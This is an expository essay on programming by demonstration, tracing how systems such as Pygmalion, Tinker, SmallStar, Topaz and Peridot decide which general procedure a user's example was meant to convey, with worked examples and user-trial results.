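# Programming by demonstration and how systems work out which procedure the user meant

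## What a demonstration leaves undecided

In programming by demonstration, also called programming by example, a user creates a reusable procedure by performing a task on an example instead of writing code. The user does the task once or a few times in ordinary software, such as a word processor or a drawing program, and the system turns the recorded actions into a procedure for new cases. Allen Cypher explained the motive in his introduction to *Watch What I Do* (1993), the collection that gathered the early systems. He wrote that knowing how to perform a task on a computer should be enough to program it. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) applies the same definition to agents built on language models and adds that people often know what they want but struggle to put it into words.

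A demonstration here means the recorded actions of a user on one concrete case, along with whatever the system records of the surrounding state. The crudest way to use a demonstration is to replay it, as macro recorders do with stored clicks and keystrokes. In an example from Cypher, a user backs up a document called "May Advertisement" by dragging its icon, and the recorder stores a drag from screen location (161, 90) to (209, 201). If the icons have moved by the next run, the same drag may drop "Phone Numbers" into the "Price List" folder. Myers, in *Demonstrational Interfaces* (1993), attributes the failure to the fact that such recorders run outside the application and receive only raw mouse and keyboard events, so the recording may not include which icon was under the pointer.

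A higher-level recording ("copy the document May Advertisement") still works after the icon has moved, but it doesn't specify which document to copy in June. *Systems* (1993), an overview of the eighteen programs in the collection, lists high-level events and generalization as two advances over macro recorders.

Generalization is the hard part, as an example from Cypher's *Eager* (1993) shows. A user selects "William" in a letter that begins "Dear William", and then "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" in a letter that begins "Dear Mrs. Julie Kincaid". Any human assistant would now select "Ms. Atkins" in "Dear Ms. Atkins", but a macro program cannot, because it cannot form the rule "all of the words following 'Dear'". The first selection alone fits "the word William", "the second word", "the last word" and "everything after 'Dear'". Each of these belongs to a candidate procedure, a general procedure that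 would reproduce the demonstration on the case where the user gave it. The second selection eliminates all of these except "everything after 'Dear'", but it also fits "from the second word to the end of the line". The user would discover the difference between these two rules only on reaching a letter that began "My Dear Ms. Atkins". *ValiAssist* (2026), a paper on feedback for programming students, makes the general point that a few demonstrations are consistent with many programs, so each system needs some way to choose.

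### From Pygmalion to the 1993 collection

The first system for programming by demonstration, Pygmalion, avoided the choice. David Canfield Smith completed it in 1975, and in *Pygmalion* (1993) he shows how a programmer would use it to define the factorial function, which multiplies together all the whole numbers from 1 to n. The screen displays icons that hold values or perform operations. The programmer draws an icon with one slot for the argument and one for the result, types 6 into the argument slot, and works out the answer while the system records the steps.

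The programmer first tests whether the argument equals 1 by dragging the 6 into an equality icon and typing a 1 beside it. Dragging the answer, "false", into a conditional icon opens the false branch, which is still empty, so the system stops and prompts the programmer for the next step. The programmer subtracts 1 from 6 and calls factorial on the resulting 5, although the definition is unfinished. Pygmalion runs the part that exists, making further calls until the argument reaches 1. The true branch then opens for the first time, and the programmer types 1 as its result. Once the programmer demonstrates the remaining multiplication, the recursion unwinds to the value for 6.

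Pygmalion never has to guess, because typing a 1 produces a constant, while dragging the 6 out of the argument slot produces a reference to whatever the slot holds on a later run. *Programming by Example* (Halbert, 1984) explains that this reading is safe because someone who copies a number from one icon to another presumably cares about the icon and not about that particular number. However, the user must set up a test for 1 while looking at a 6. Smith conceded that a system meant to open programming to more people thus relied on planning that only experienced programmers do well. He also called Pygmalion a toy. On a machine with 64 kilobytes of memory, it could compute the factorial of 3 but ran out of space computing the factorial of 4.

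*A Programming by Demonstration Chronology* (Maulsby and Turransky, 1993) traces the phrase "programming by demonstration" to Gael Curry's work of 1978. It dates Tinker, for writing Lisp programs, to 1979; SmallStar, for an office desktop, to 1984; Peridot, for building menus and scroll bars, to 1986; Metamouse, for drawing, to 1988; and Eager, for repetitive work in Apple's HyperCard, to 1990. Sixteen people met at Apple in March 1992 for the field's first workshop, which led to the book *Watch What I Do*.

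### Why this object, and what happens next

The field still uses a concept from Halbert's thesis, the data description, for the first half of the problem. A data description is the rule by which a procedure picks an object in a new situation, such as "the first word in the document" or "the rectangle created in the previous step". Halbert saw four reasons why an object might appear in a demonstration. It may be a constant, which is the same on every run; the result of an earlier step; a placeholder for a parameter, which changes from run to run; or an object the user chose from among others because of some characteristic or relationship.

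The last of these causes the most trouble, because the user selects the files by eye. In Halbert's example, a user wants to delete all programs written in BASIC. With a typed command, the user writes "delete *.BAS", which contains the rule. On a graphical desktop, the same user sees A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS, selects the first and third, and deletes them. The recording doesn't include the rule the user applied. A system that looks for a pattern might infer A*.BAS, A*.* or *.BAS, since all three match the two deleted files and exclude LETTER.TXT. Only a file such as B.BAS or A.TXT would distinguish them. Halbert concluded that a system can guess what the user means but can never be sure.

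A demonstration is more ambiguous when the object it uses is in a container. If a user prints a document in a folder, the next run might print that same document or whatever the folder then holds. Both are plausible, so the procedure needs a description of the folder as well as of the document.

A demonstration can also leave loops, conditionals and parameters undecided. If a user deletes two files, they may have meant only those two or every file that matches. Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby, in *Characterizing PBD Systems* (1993), distinguish loops that run through a set, loops that count, and loops that continue until some condition holds, and a short recording may fit more than one of them. Conditionals are harder to infer because one recording shows only one path and usually doesn't show the user's reason for taking it. Myers gives a minimal example in which a click should toggle a setting.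 If the click turns the setting on in the demonstration, the recording fits "toggle" and "always turn on" equally well, so the user has to demonstrate again from the opposite state. Myers admits that choosing "toggle" from a menu would be quicker.

### Who does the generalizing

An inferring system guesses how to generalize the demonstration, while a non-inferring system, such as Pygmalion, requires the user to specify the generalization. In SmallStar, another non-inferring system, the user can choose a data description from a sheet of alternatives. Myers offers a practical way to tell the two kinds apart. Bugs aside, only an inferring system can propose a wrong action when the user has made no mistake.

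Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist who introduced the idea of direct manipulation, objected to that possibility of blameless error. At a conference panel in 1991 he argued that complex inference by the computer takes control and predictability away from users. Myers replied that modern applications have grown too complicated for anyone to specify fully what they should do, so something has to fill in the rest, and that good feedback can keep users in control. His point about complexity is hard to dispute, but his point about feedback is weaker. Feedback helps only with errors that the user notices, and Myers himself lists undetected errors, which leave behind a faulty procedure, among the drawbacks of guessing. But systems that don't infer are also difficult for ordinary users. Cypher and colleagues judged that people have more control over them but all too easily get bogged down in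 creating a program.

Inferring systems generalize in two main ways. Similarity-based generalization keeps the features that several examples share. Explanation-based generalization uses prior knowledge of the domain to pick the features that matter from a single example. Given the two letters, a similarity-based system would compare "William" with "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" and find that both follow "Dear". An explanation-based system that knew how letters open could reach the same rule from "Dear William" alone. Comparing examples preserves coincidences, so if both letters happen to be in Times, the typeface becomes part of the rule. Prior knowledge misleads the system when the user's case is unusual. Myers, Smith and colleagues note in their glossary for the 1993 collection that some researchers apply the term "explanation-based" loosely, to systems whose knowledge amounts to a few rules of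 thumb.

The glossary argues briefly that a system cannot choose a description from examples alone, without prior preferences. The most specific description that covers the examples is just a list of them, "William or Mrs. Julie Kincaid", which is no help with Ms. Atkins. The most general description accepts everything except the known negative examples, the cases that show what the procedure must not do. Any useful description lies between these extremes, and the examples do not determine which one to choose. Machine-learning researchers call whatever determines the choice a bias. It can lie in the vocabulary of features, in the logical forms that a description may take, or in an order of preference among the remaining descriptions. The first two can exclude the right description. A drawing system whose vocabulary contains only touching and types of object cannot directly express "a third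 as wide as it is high", however many examples it is given. A system that can combine features only with "and" can describe red rectangles under 15 pixels high, but not rectangles that are red, orange or brown.

Negative examples would help, but they are awkward to demonstrate. Cypher and colleagues ask how a user would show that an object was chosen because it is *not* red. Some systems instead make a prediction and treat the user's rejection of it as a negative example.

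### The width of a pillar

Cypher and colleagues work through one such choice. A user of Mondrian, a graphical editor that learns new drawing commands, is drawing an arch inside a square. The first and final pillars are both 40 pixels wide and 120 high, and the square measures 120 by 120. Cypher and colleagues list six valid descriptions of the final pillar's width. The table gives the width that each description would produce in the original drawing and in two further arches constructed for comparison. One enlarges everything by half, and the other has pillars 50 wide and 180 high in an enclosing rectangle 240 wide.

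| Description of the final pillar's width | Original arch | Everything × 1.5 | Changed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A third of its own height | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| A third of the width of the enclosing shape | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| The width of the first pillar | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| The width of the object created in the command before last | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| A third of the first pillar's height | 40 | 60 | 60 |
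| *Width the user draws* | *40* | *60* | *50* |

To choose among the six, Cypher and colleagues suppose a handful of heuristics. Simple ratios (1/1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/3) take priority over other relationships, relationships within one object take priority over those between objects, and the ratio rule outranks the single-object rule. These rules select "a third of its own height". If the ratios were also ranked in the order listed, 1/1 would come first and the rules would instead select the width of the first pillar. A user who wanted matching pillars would get them with the ranked ratios, but not with the unranked ones if the arch had other proportions.

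This ambiguity concerns only one width in one step. If a procedure has five steps, each with six valid descriptions of its object, and the choices are independent, the demonstration fits 6^5 = 7,776 candidate procedures, not counting those with loops or conditionals. A step can also have more than six valid descriptions. For example, "the width of the square minus 80 pixels" also fits the original arch.

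The system can ask for another example, but how much that helps depends on what the example varies. Suppose the user gives the enlarged arch. Scaling preserves every ratio, so descriptions based on ratios still fit, and only "40 pixels" is ruled out of the six. If the same happens at the other four steps, 5^5 = 3,125 candidates remain. The arch with changed proportions rules out four of the six descriptions, and the same result at every step would leave 2^5 = 32 candidates. A user who does not know which candidates remain has no particular reason to choose the more informative example.

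A system that can list its candidate procedures might work out what to vary on its own. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) presents a program called Socrates that does this for photo editing. In the paper's main example, a user blurs every face in a picture except Alice's. Alice is blonde and smiling, so "blur everyone who is not smiling" and "blur everyone who is not blonde" both fit. Socrates looks for conditions under which the candidates would produce different results, such as a picture in which Alice is not smiling but someone else is, and gives the user a multiple-choice question about that imagined picture.

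### What a system assumes of its teacher

Even the arch with changed proportions fits both "the width of the first pillar" and "the width of the object created in the command before last." The user would have to draw the parts in a different order to show which was meant. But most systems are designed for users who don't change the order, because they rely on felicity conditions. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) used this term for the tacit conventions that a learner assumes a good teacher will follow.

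Cypher and colleagues apply four conditions to demonstrations, and find that users often break them. First, the user should show all the work. Someone demonstrating how to make text bold and italic may start with text that is already bold and give only the italic command, which leaves half of the procedure out of the recording. Second, the user should be consistent, but people reorder steps when the order doesn't affect the result, or reach the same result through different commands. Third, the demonstration should be correct, but users may change the wrong item and then undo the change, and a literal recorder keeps both actions. Fourth, the demonstration should include no unnecessary actions. A user who clicks on two or three objects before settling on the right one has done nothing wrong, but the system may not be able to tell which clicks matter.

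VanLehn's own list was somewhat different. As Maulsby and Turransky report it, a teacher should show all steps, do them correctly, introduce at most one new branch per lesson, and make invisible objects and relations visible. The last requirement applies directly to data descriptions. Halbert's user breaks it by finding the BASIC files by eye, which doesn't look like a mistake.

Some systems avoid part of this problem by ignoring the user's actions. Tourmaline, a text formatter, examines only the finished text, so the order of the steps and any corrected mistakes don't affect it. This works because Tourmaline already has a lot of information about how headings, tables and bibliographies look.

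### What a system can know

Cypher and colleagues sort the knowledge that can guide a choice into seven kinds: the user's actions, the attributes of objects, the surrounding context, the application domain, the world in general, the individual user, and inference itself (which patterns to look for and how to rank them). In an example from Cypher's introduction, a user selects "Re: meeting next week" in the subject line of a message. The user might want the subject, its first four words, everything but the first word of the third line, any subject that begins with "Re:", or any subject to do with next week's meeting. From the action alone, a word processor might record "characters 34 through 54". With context, it could also record that the word "Subject:" comes just before the selection. With knowledge of the domain, it could identify the line as a field that every memo has. It would need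 some knowledge of the world to recognize that another message could be about the same meeting without using the same words.

A system that knows too little about its domain can learn meaningless procedures. The Predictive Calculator, an early system that learned sequences of keystrokes, knew almost nothing about arithmetic and would learn strings such as "1 1 + + 1 1 + +". In the 1993 systems, most of the knowledge came from designers who had kept to a narrow domain. Alan Kay, in his *Foreword* to the collection, thought this restriction was necessary for the time being, because people's intentions vary so widely that a system can recognize only the simplest ones unless the context is severely restricted. He expected large models of human common sense to arrive eventually, but left open whether they would work without the user stating the goal.

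Common sense does not cover the sixth kind of knowledge, about the individual user. A mail program might make better guesses if it had stored the fact that a certain person always files messages from Jean Miller in the Miller folder. Cypher and colleagues observed that systems of their generation could produce such a rule as a program, but that none added it to the knowledge they used for later guesses. *Just Like This* (2026) finds the same gap in plans for agents built on language models. An agent with information about what objects normally do may still lack information about what this user would like them to do. The paper proposes that an agent should work out which detail is unresolved and ask for a name, a point, a number or a further demonstration, whichever would settle it.

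## Tinker and SmallStar: the user states the generalization

Tinker makes no inferences, though it can be mistaken for a system that does because it builds conditional and recursive programs from several examples. The summary sheet at the end of Henry Lieberman's chapter, *Tinker*, lists it as doing no inferencing and as prompting the user to resolve any ambiguities. Lieberman wrote the system at MIT for people learning to program in Lisp. He was already trying to prevent this confusion when *Seeing What Your Programs Are Doing* (Lieberman, 1982) contrasted Tinker with research that tried to infer a procedure from its inputs and outputs alone. A programmer would tell such a system that reversing the list A B C gives C B A, and the system would have to work out how. He thought this was hopeless for larger problems. In Tinker, the user works through the steps and also indicates what each step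 refers to.

### Stacking blocks

Lieberman's main example is a procedure called Stack, which puts one block on top of another. The user already has a function, Move-Block, that moves a single block. The user starts by calling Stack on two blocks, Block-A and Block-B, as if the procedure existed, and names the arguments From and To. Tinker lists both arguments in a window that pairs each value with the code that produced it. The first entry has the value Block-A and the code From.

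The user then types Move-Block and selects the two entries as its arguments. On the screen, Block-A moves onto Block-B. In Lisp, a function's name comes before its arguments. Tinker runs each step on the values but builds the program from the code, so it adds (Move-Block From To) to the program rather than (Move-Block Block-A Block-B). The two blocks become parameters only because the user named them as arguments beforehand.

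In the second example the user wants Block-X on Block-Y, but Block-Z is sitting on Block-X. The obvious demonstration, moving Block-Z to the table and then Block-X onto Block-Y, works on the screen but leaves a program that moves Block-Z on every later run, whatever block is in the way. The user must instead type Above and select the entry for Block-X. The result is again Block-Z, but with the code (Above From), a data description meaning "the block on top of the one to be moved".

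Next, the user calls Stack on that entry and the table. Stack now has one finished definition, from Block-A and Block-B, and one that the user is still writing, so Tinker cannot determine which one the call refers to. It prompts the user to choose the example most similar to (Stack Block-Z The-Table). The user picks the first example, since Block-Z has nothing on top of it, and Tinker moves Block-Z to the table. The user finishes by moving Block-X onto Block-Y.

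Tinker now has two sets of steps for Stack and no rule for choosing between them. It displays both examples at once and asks for an expression that is true in one and false in the other. The user supplies Cleartop?, which checks that a block has nothing above it. This is true of Block-A and false of Block-X, so Tinker accepts it. The steps amount to the following procedure, in which "progn" means "do these in order":

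```
(defun Stack (From To)
  (if (Cleartop? From)
      (Move-Block From To)
      (progn
        (Stack (Above From) The-Table)
        (Move-Block From To))))
```

Once the conditional is in place, it replaces the question about similarity. Suppose Block-W sits on Block-Z, which sits on Block-X, forming a tower of three that the user never demonstrated. Block-X is covered, so Stack calls itself on Block-Z. Block-Z is also covered, so Stack calls itself again on Block-W. Block-W is clear, so Stack moves it to the table, then moves Block-Z to the table and Block-X onto Block-Y.

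The procedure still doesn't check the To block for obstacles, because neither example had anything on top of that block, and Tinker doesn't warn the user about the omission. Lieberman fixes this with a third example, in which Block 1 must go onto Block 2 and the obstacle is on Block 2. He reports that the program can then stack Block D on Block G with obstacles on both.

Whether it can do so depends on how the user ends the third demonstration. Suppose the program first tests whether the To block is clear, and the table always counts as clear. After removing the obstacle from Block 2, the user could finish with either (Move-Block From To) or (Stack From To). Both put Block 1 on Block 2, because Block 1 is clear. With Block D, however, Move-Block would try to move a covered block, while Stack would uncover it first. An inferring system faces the same kind of ambiguity, but here the user resolves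 it, perhaps without noticing the choice.

The tests that users supply can go wrong in a similar way. Lieberman (1982), in *Constructing Graphical User Interfaces By Example*, builds a miniature spreadsheet with boxes for a price, a tax and a total. In the first example only the price is known, so the procedure leaves the boxes alone. In the second, the price is 100 and the tax 5, and the user shows how to put their sum in the third box. Tinker requires a test that is true in one example and false in the other, and the user supplies one that checks whether more than one box is unknown. But if someone fills in the price and the total and leaves the tax blank, only one box is unknown, and the program tries to add 100 to the question mark in the tax box. Lieberman mentions that further examples could teach the program to subtract, but the user has to think of them.

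Because every branch comes from an example, Lieberman could claim that no untested code ends up in a Tinker program. This is an advantage over ordinary programming, where a branch may not run until long after it was written. But the guarantee is modest, because the faulty programs above also worked on one example per branch.

### Record first, edit afterwards

SmallStar was for people who did not want to learn Lisp. Halbert's *SmallStar* describes it as a working simulation of the Xerox Star, an office system that showed documents, folders and printers as icons on a desktop. The user presses Start Recording, does the task, and presses Stop Recording. SmallStar then displays the result as an English-like transcript with small pictures for the icons, and the user generalizes the procedure in this transcript.

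In an early version of SmallStar, users had to generalize during the recording. Before using an icon, they chose from a menu whether the program should later look for the same name, look in the same place, or ask for a similar object. Halbert found that users, including himself, often forgot to make this choice. Moving it to the end let them concentrate on the task. ALLOY, a much later system, likewise lets users edit the workflow it makes from their demonstration.

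The recording still needs some description of each object in the meantime, so SmallStar supplies a default. It always describes an icon by its name, whatever the example looks like, and it describes the containers as well. If the user drags a document called "Treaty" out of a folder called "Negotiations", the program will look for a document with the first name inside a folder with the second. To change this, the user selects the document in the transcript and opens its description sheet, which lists the alternatives. Suppose that "Treaty" was the first document in the folder, and that by the next run the folder holds "Budget", "Treaty" and "Tariffs", in that order:

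| Choice on the sheet | What it selects | Document moved on the next run |
|---|---|---|
| NAME (the default) | A document whose name matches a pattern, here "Treaty" | "Treaty" |
| POSITION | The first or last document in the folder, here the first | "Budget" |
| PROMPT | Whatever the user picks when the program runs | The user's choice |
| ANY | Any document in the folder | One of the three, or all three inside a loop |

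PROMPT turns the document into a parameter. NAME also accepts patterns such as "Chapter*", so a user can give the system a rule that selecting files by eye does not express.

SmallStar does make one assumption about how objects relate. If the same object appears twice in a recording, both steps share one description, so changing it for one step changes it for the other. Halbert reports that this rarely goes wrong, but it would if a user who meant to print two documents on two printers sent both to the same printer during the demonstration because the other was broken. The user can then separate the two references by hand.

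Users add loops in the transcript too. To empty the "Negotiations" folder, the user records moving one document, changes its description to ANY, selects the move step and chooses Repeat from a menu. This wraps the step in a loop with a blank for the set of objects, which the user fills by copying in the document's description.

Conditionals work similarly. In Halbert's example, an office normally sends parcels by fourth-class mail but uses first class for anything under a pound. The user records changing "Fourth" to "First" on a mailing form and then printing the form. Afterwards, the user wraps the change in an "if" with the condition that the weight is less than 1. SmallStar needs only the example in which the change happens, whereas Tinker would have needed a second complete example.

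In Halbert's most instructive example, the default description is wrong. A customer phones to order five handsaws but doesn't know the part number. The user types "handsaw" on an order form, then starts recording and copies the part number from the handsaw row of a parts table. The default description of a table row is its position, so the program will always copy from row 2. When the next customer orders hawks, it returns the part number for handsaws. Typing "handsaw" as a pattern for the row would give the same result. The user has to specify that the name in the row must match the name on the order form, by creating a description of one piece of text and putting it in the description sheet of another.

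SmallStar does not flag the original mistake, because "row 2" reproduces the demonstration perfectly. Halbert wrote that the defaults were superficial guesses and that much of the time they were not expected to be right. SmallStar gave users an easy way to correct them.

Halbert tested the system with five Xerox employees, for one to two hours each. They had little trouble with data descriptions, and all five said they would use such a system if Star had one. One got stuck because she wanted the two newest documents in a folder, which the sheet did not offer. Some had difficulty with loops, which Halbert blamed on the word "any". One user wanted to replace it with "every" or "all". The trials were informal, and all five users had at least some programming experience, so the results could not show whether people who had never programmed would manage.

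### Whether to guess at all

Myers had defended inference against Shneiderman in 1991 and had built inferring systems himself, but he left inference out of Topaz, a framework for recording scripts in drawing programs and other graphical editors. In *Scripting Graphical Applications by Demonstration*, Myers (1998) says he did so because systems that infer can guess wrong and it is hard to give their users suitable feedback and control.

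His alternative came from text editors, where people had recorded macros successfully for years. A typical macro in the editor Emacs searches for the next occurrence of some text and then changes it. Because the search is recorded too, the macro already contains the rule for finding the text. Graphical editors had no equivalent, because users picked objects by pointing at them. Topaz lets users search for the next object with certain properties, such as a color or a type, or step from one object to the next, and it records these moves. With this approach, Halbert's user would have had to find the BASIC files with a command instead of by eye.

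Topaz users can also generalize any value in the finished script by double-clicking on it. For an object, a dialogue box lets them choose the original object, whatever is selected at that point in the script, an object that the user picks during the run, or the result of an earlier command. Myers acknowledges that the idea comes from SmallStar's description sheets, but Topaz supplies the boxes to any application built with the same toolkit.

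Topaz makes one generalization automatically. If a script creates an object and later changes it, each run changes the newly created object, not the one from the demonstration. Users could reverse this in the dialogue box, but Myers reported that nobody had yet needed to. Halbert had met the same problem in his first version of SmallStar, which stored direct references to objects. A program that copied a document and edited the copy would, on the next run, make a new copy but edit the old one. Topaz's heuristic is safe because the alternative is nearly always useless. Few choices in a demonstration are so one-sided. For example, when a system must choose between describing a document as "Treaty" and as "the first document in the folder", neither is an obvious default.

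For everything else, Topaz leaves the choice to the user. With the arch from Mondrian, users decide whether a pillar's width should be constant or proportional to the rectangle around it, so no ranking of heuristics can override their choice. However, the menu choices that Myers lists can tie a width to another object's width but not to the pillar's own height. He planned to let users write their own expressions but had not yet built this. Halbert's user who wanted the two newest documents faced the same kind of limit. Users of a menu can see that the right choice is missing. An inferring system can also express only some descriptions, but its users may not notice, because it can choose another description that happens to fit.

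The case for inference is that users who must state everything have to plan like programmers. Halbert himself had argued that programming is hard partly because it requires abstract planning without feedback. Demonstration was supposed to remove that burden, but Tinker and SmallStar bring some of it back. A Tinker user has to realize, before touching Block-Z, that what matters about it is its position on top of Block-X. A SmallStar user has to read the transcript and work out which steps belong in a loop.

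Topaz can require even more foresight. A script that draws an arch inside every rectangle also creates new rectangles as parts of the arches, and could go on to draw arches inside those. Myers's solution is to start with the last object in the drawing order and work backwards. New objects are added to the end of that order, so the script never reaches them. He describes this as something a "sophisticated user" might do, and it is the sort of trick that programmers learn and other people don't. Myers reports no user trials that would show how many people could find it.

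Halbert's trials suggest that stating the generalization is harder for users in some situations than in others. His users coped well when they could pick a description from a list for an object they had just used. They had difficulty with loops, which may have been partly a matter of wording. One user began recording before she had worked out what she wanted the program to do, and needed coaching to state the task clearly. A description sheet doesn't help with that problem, but an inferring system would also have had trouble, because she did not yet have a clear intention to infer.

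Systems that don't infer can also produce wrong generalizations. The handsaw program puts some strain on Myers's test of blameless error, which only inferring systems are supposed to fail, because the user demonstrated the task correctly and the program still went wrong on the next order. Arguably the user should have checked the description of the row, but the demonstration gave no reason to suspect a problem. SmallStar's protection against such errors comes from displaying the description, so it helps only users who read it.

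A little inference would have helped here. The word "handsaw" was both on the order form and in the row the user chose, so a system that compared the two could have found the match. SmallStar did not use the match because its defaults never depend on the example. A system that did could still be wrong, since a part can share a name with something irrelevant, but it could propose the match and let the user accept or reject it. Myers had already built Peridot to work this way, using rules to make guesses and asking the user to confirm each one.

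## Peridot: rules guess and the user confirms

Peridot is a drawing program that turns pictures of menus and scroll bars into working ones. Brad Myers built it for interface designers who do not program, completing it in 1987 during his doctoral research at the University of Toronto. Myers reports in *Peridot* that it can make menus, scroll bars, sliders, panels of check boxes and nearly everything else in the Macintosh interface of the time, except parts that take typed text. To make a menu, the designer draws one with a particular list of words. Peridot writes a Lisp procedure that an application can call with any other list, and the menu adjusts to fit.

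SmallStar's users generalized their programs by editing a transcript. Myers thought any written language would be too hard for non-programmers, so Peridot normally hides the program. As the designer draws, Peridot guesses each generalization and asks the designer whether it is right. Like Tourmaline, it works from the objects on the screen rather than a recording of the user's actions.

Before drawing anything, the designer types a name for the procedure and for each of its inputs, with an example value for each input. The designer needs these values because a menu, for example, can't be drawn without words to put in it. Some inputs, the parameters, stay fixed while the interface is on the screen, like the words in a menu. Others, which Myers calls active values, change as someone uses the interface, such as the word currently under the pointer.

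### The rules

Peridot has about 60 rules, and 50 of them look for geometric relationships between objects. Each of these has a test, a constraint and a message in English. A constraint is a relationship that the system maintains from then on, so when one object moves or grows, the other adjusts to match.

Cypher and colleagues describe a rule called "centered-horizontally". Its test checks whether a new rectangle lies inside another one with about the same margin on each side. Every test has some tolerance built in. If the drawing passes, Peridot displays the rule's message as a question. If the designer agrees, Peridot adds a constraint that keeps the sides of the inner rectangle a fixed distance from the sides of the outer one, and redraws the rectangle to match. Designers can therefore draw quickly and sloppily, because the constraints correct the drawing. Those who tried Peridot told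 Myers that this was worth the time they spent answering questions.

Several rules may match the same drawing, so Peridot tries them in a fixed order based on the types of the objects, how specific each rule is, and how common the relationship seemed to be. Types matter because, for example, text is more likely than another rectangle to be centered at the top of a rectangle. Rules that determine an object's whole position and size come before rules that determine only some of these. If a designer draws a rectangle slightly below and to the right of another of the same size, the rule "same size" would match but leave the position open, so it makes sense to try "same size, at this offset" first. Some objects need two partial rules. For example, the black bar that marks the current item in a menu can take its left edge and width from a rectangle, and its top and height from the item's text.

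The designer can answer "yes", "no" or "almost". After a "no", Peridot moves to the next matching rule. After an "almost", which means the relationship is right but the number is wrong, the designer can correct the number, for example by changing an offset from 9 pixels to 10.

Mondrian's heuristics for the pillar also ranked the possible descriptions, but Mondrian used the top-ranked one without asking. Metamouse, which rates the ways objects touch, also acts on its highest-ranked candidates. Peridot's ranking only sets the order of its questions. If the right rule is third, the designer has to type "n" twice, which is little extra work as long as the designer recognizes the wrong guesses.

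### A property sheet

Myers's main example is a property sheet, a panel of labeled boxes where people check the text styles they want. The procedure has one parameter, Items, whose example value is a list of labels that starts with "Bold". It also has one active value, Selected-Props, which holds the currently checked labels, "Italic" and "Underline" in the example.

The designer draws a gray rectangle, which will be the shadow of a box, and then a black rectangle on top of it, roughly the same size and offset by about 9 pixels. Peridot asks whether to keep this arrangement, with blinking icons that point to the two rectangles. The designer types "y", and Peridot makes the black rectangle exactly the same size as the gray one. The designer then draws a white rectangle inside the black one, and Peridot correctly guesses that the designer wants an even border all around.

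For the label, the designer selects the first element of Items in the window that lists the parameters and places it to the right of the box. Peridot guesses that the text should be centered vertically beside the white rectangle. It doesn't have to guess where the text comes from, because the designer selected it from the parameter. The program therefore refers to the first element of the list, not the specific word "Bold". Dragging the 6 out of the argument slot in Pygmalion works the same way. Peridot is an inferring system, as Myers says, but its users still state some of the most important generalizations themselves.

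The designer then copies the whole group below the original and changes the copied label to the second element of Items. Peridot proposes a loop when a drawing uses the first two elements of a list, so it asks whether to display the remaining elements in the same way. If the designer answers "yes", the other rows appear immediately.

To build the loop, Peridot has to work out which objects belong to each row. The designer has drawn them in this order:

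gray, black, white, **label 1**, gray, black, white, **label 2**

Three objects lie between the two labels, so a row consists of three rectangles and a label. This count works only if the designer draws both rows in the same order, one right after the other, with the label last. If the label came before the white rectangle, the three objects between the labels would be the white rectangle of the first row and the gray and black rectangles of the second. Peridot would still detect the loop, but it would ask the designer to select the objects in it. Myers says users never noticed these restrictions, probably because the Copy command preserves the order.

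Peridot then compares the matching objects in the two rows, gray rectangle with gray rectangle and label with label. It treats any property with the same value in both rows as a constant. In the property sheet, only the vertical positions and the text of the labels differ. Suppose the first gray rectangle is 40 pixels from the top of the window, the second is 70, and both are 20 pixels from the left. Peridot would place the third 100 pixels from the top and 20 from the left. It recognizes only simple differences like this one, and it notifies the designer if it cannot calculate how a property should change.

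Peridot also has to generalize the constraints. The designer confirmed that the label "Bold" should be centered beside one particular white rectangle, but the third label has to be centered beside the third rectangle. Peridot generates names for the objects each time the loop runs and builds the constraints from those names.

Two rows don't fully determine the remaining ones. They fit a single column of boxes, but also columns of two, with the third box at the top of a new column. Peridot always assumes the simple pattern, and here the designer can see the result on the screen and undo it.

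Editing a finished loop would raise the same kind of ambiguity. A designer who made the fourth box larger could want all the boxes larger or only that one. Peridot prompts the designer to choose between changing the loop and making an exception. If the designer chooses to change the loop, Peridot removes the generated rows and restores the two that the designer drew. This also lets the designer edit both rows when the current list has only one element and the screen would otherwise show only one row.

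### What the mouse should do

The property sheet still needs to respond to clicks. The designer draws a check mark centered in one of the boxes and places a picture of a mouse over it, with the middle button down. This simulated mouse is necessary because the designer is using the real one to give commands to Peridot. The designer then tells Peridot to infer the behavior.

Peridot gets most of its answers from the drawing and the example values. There is only one active value, so the check mark presumably depends on it. Because that value's example is a list rather than a single label, Peridot guesses that people can check several boxes instead of only one. The check mark is centered in an object that belongs to a loop, which suggests that clicking picks an element of that loop. If the check mark could move only within the limits of another object, Peridot would treat it like the indicator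 of a scroll bar. In other cases, Peridot guesses that the object should blink on and off or move freely.

These guesses depend on the constraints the designer has already accepted, so a wrong constraint can lead to the wrong behavior. For example, a designer who forgot to center the check mark in its box would get a different guess about what a click should do.

Peridot asks the designer whether a click should check the box, clear it or switch it to the opposite state, rather than trying to infer this. The designer types "t" for toggle. Defining one mouse behavior takes about eight questions, each with a one-letter answer. Some confirm guesses, and others cover things the demonstration doesn't show, such as whether the highlight should follow the mouse while the button is down.

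Designers can also give negative examples. In one of Myers's menus, unavailable items are gray and dotted lines separate groups of items. The designer demonstrates that the black bar should not appear over the gray items or the dotted lines. Peridot supports only a limited set of conditions for such exceptions, but the designer can show any graphical response to those conditions.

### How well it worked

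Myers reports that Peridot's first guess about a geometric relationship is right about 80% of the time, and that it almost always finds the right rule within three guesses. He doesn't say how many drawings or designers these figures come from. If the guesses are independent, a designer who draws five objects has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of seeing at least one wrong first guess that they should reject.

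Myers added 16 of the 50 geometric rules after watching people use Peridot, most of them because of the first few users. Later users didn't need any new rules, which he took as a sign that the set was nearly complete. That may be right for menus and scroll bars, but those were what he asked people to build, so the tests don't show whether the rules would be enough for other kinds of interface.

Ten people tried Peridot for about two hours each. Five were experienced programmers, and five had never programmed but had used a mouse. After about an hour and a half of guided instruction, they could create a menu of their own design without help. In a separate comparison, six expert programmers implemented a particular menu with whatever hardware and software they preferred, some from scratch and some by modifying existing code. This took them between 50 and 500 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 minutes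 using Peridot.

The gap probably reflects a real advantage, since even the slowest time with Peridot was less than a third of the fastest time without it. But the Peridot times exclude the learning period. Someone who needed the full hour and a half of instruction would have spent at least 94 minutes on a first menu, longer than the fastest programmer took without Peridot. Myers called both tests informal and described the whole field's user studies as "far from conclusive". The results cover speed and whether people could finish, but not the number of errors in the finished procedures, such as menus that looked right with the example words and wrong with others.

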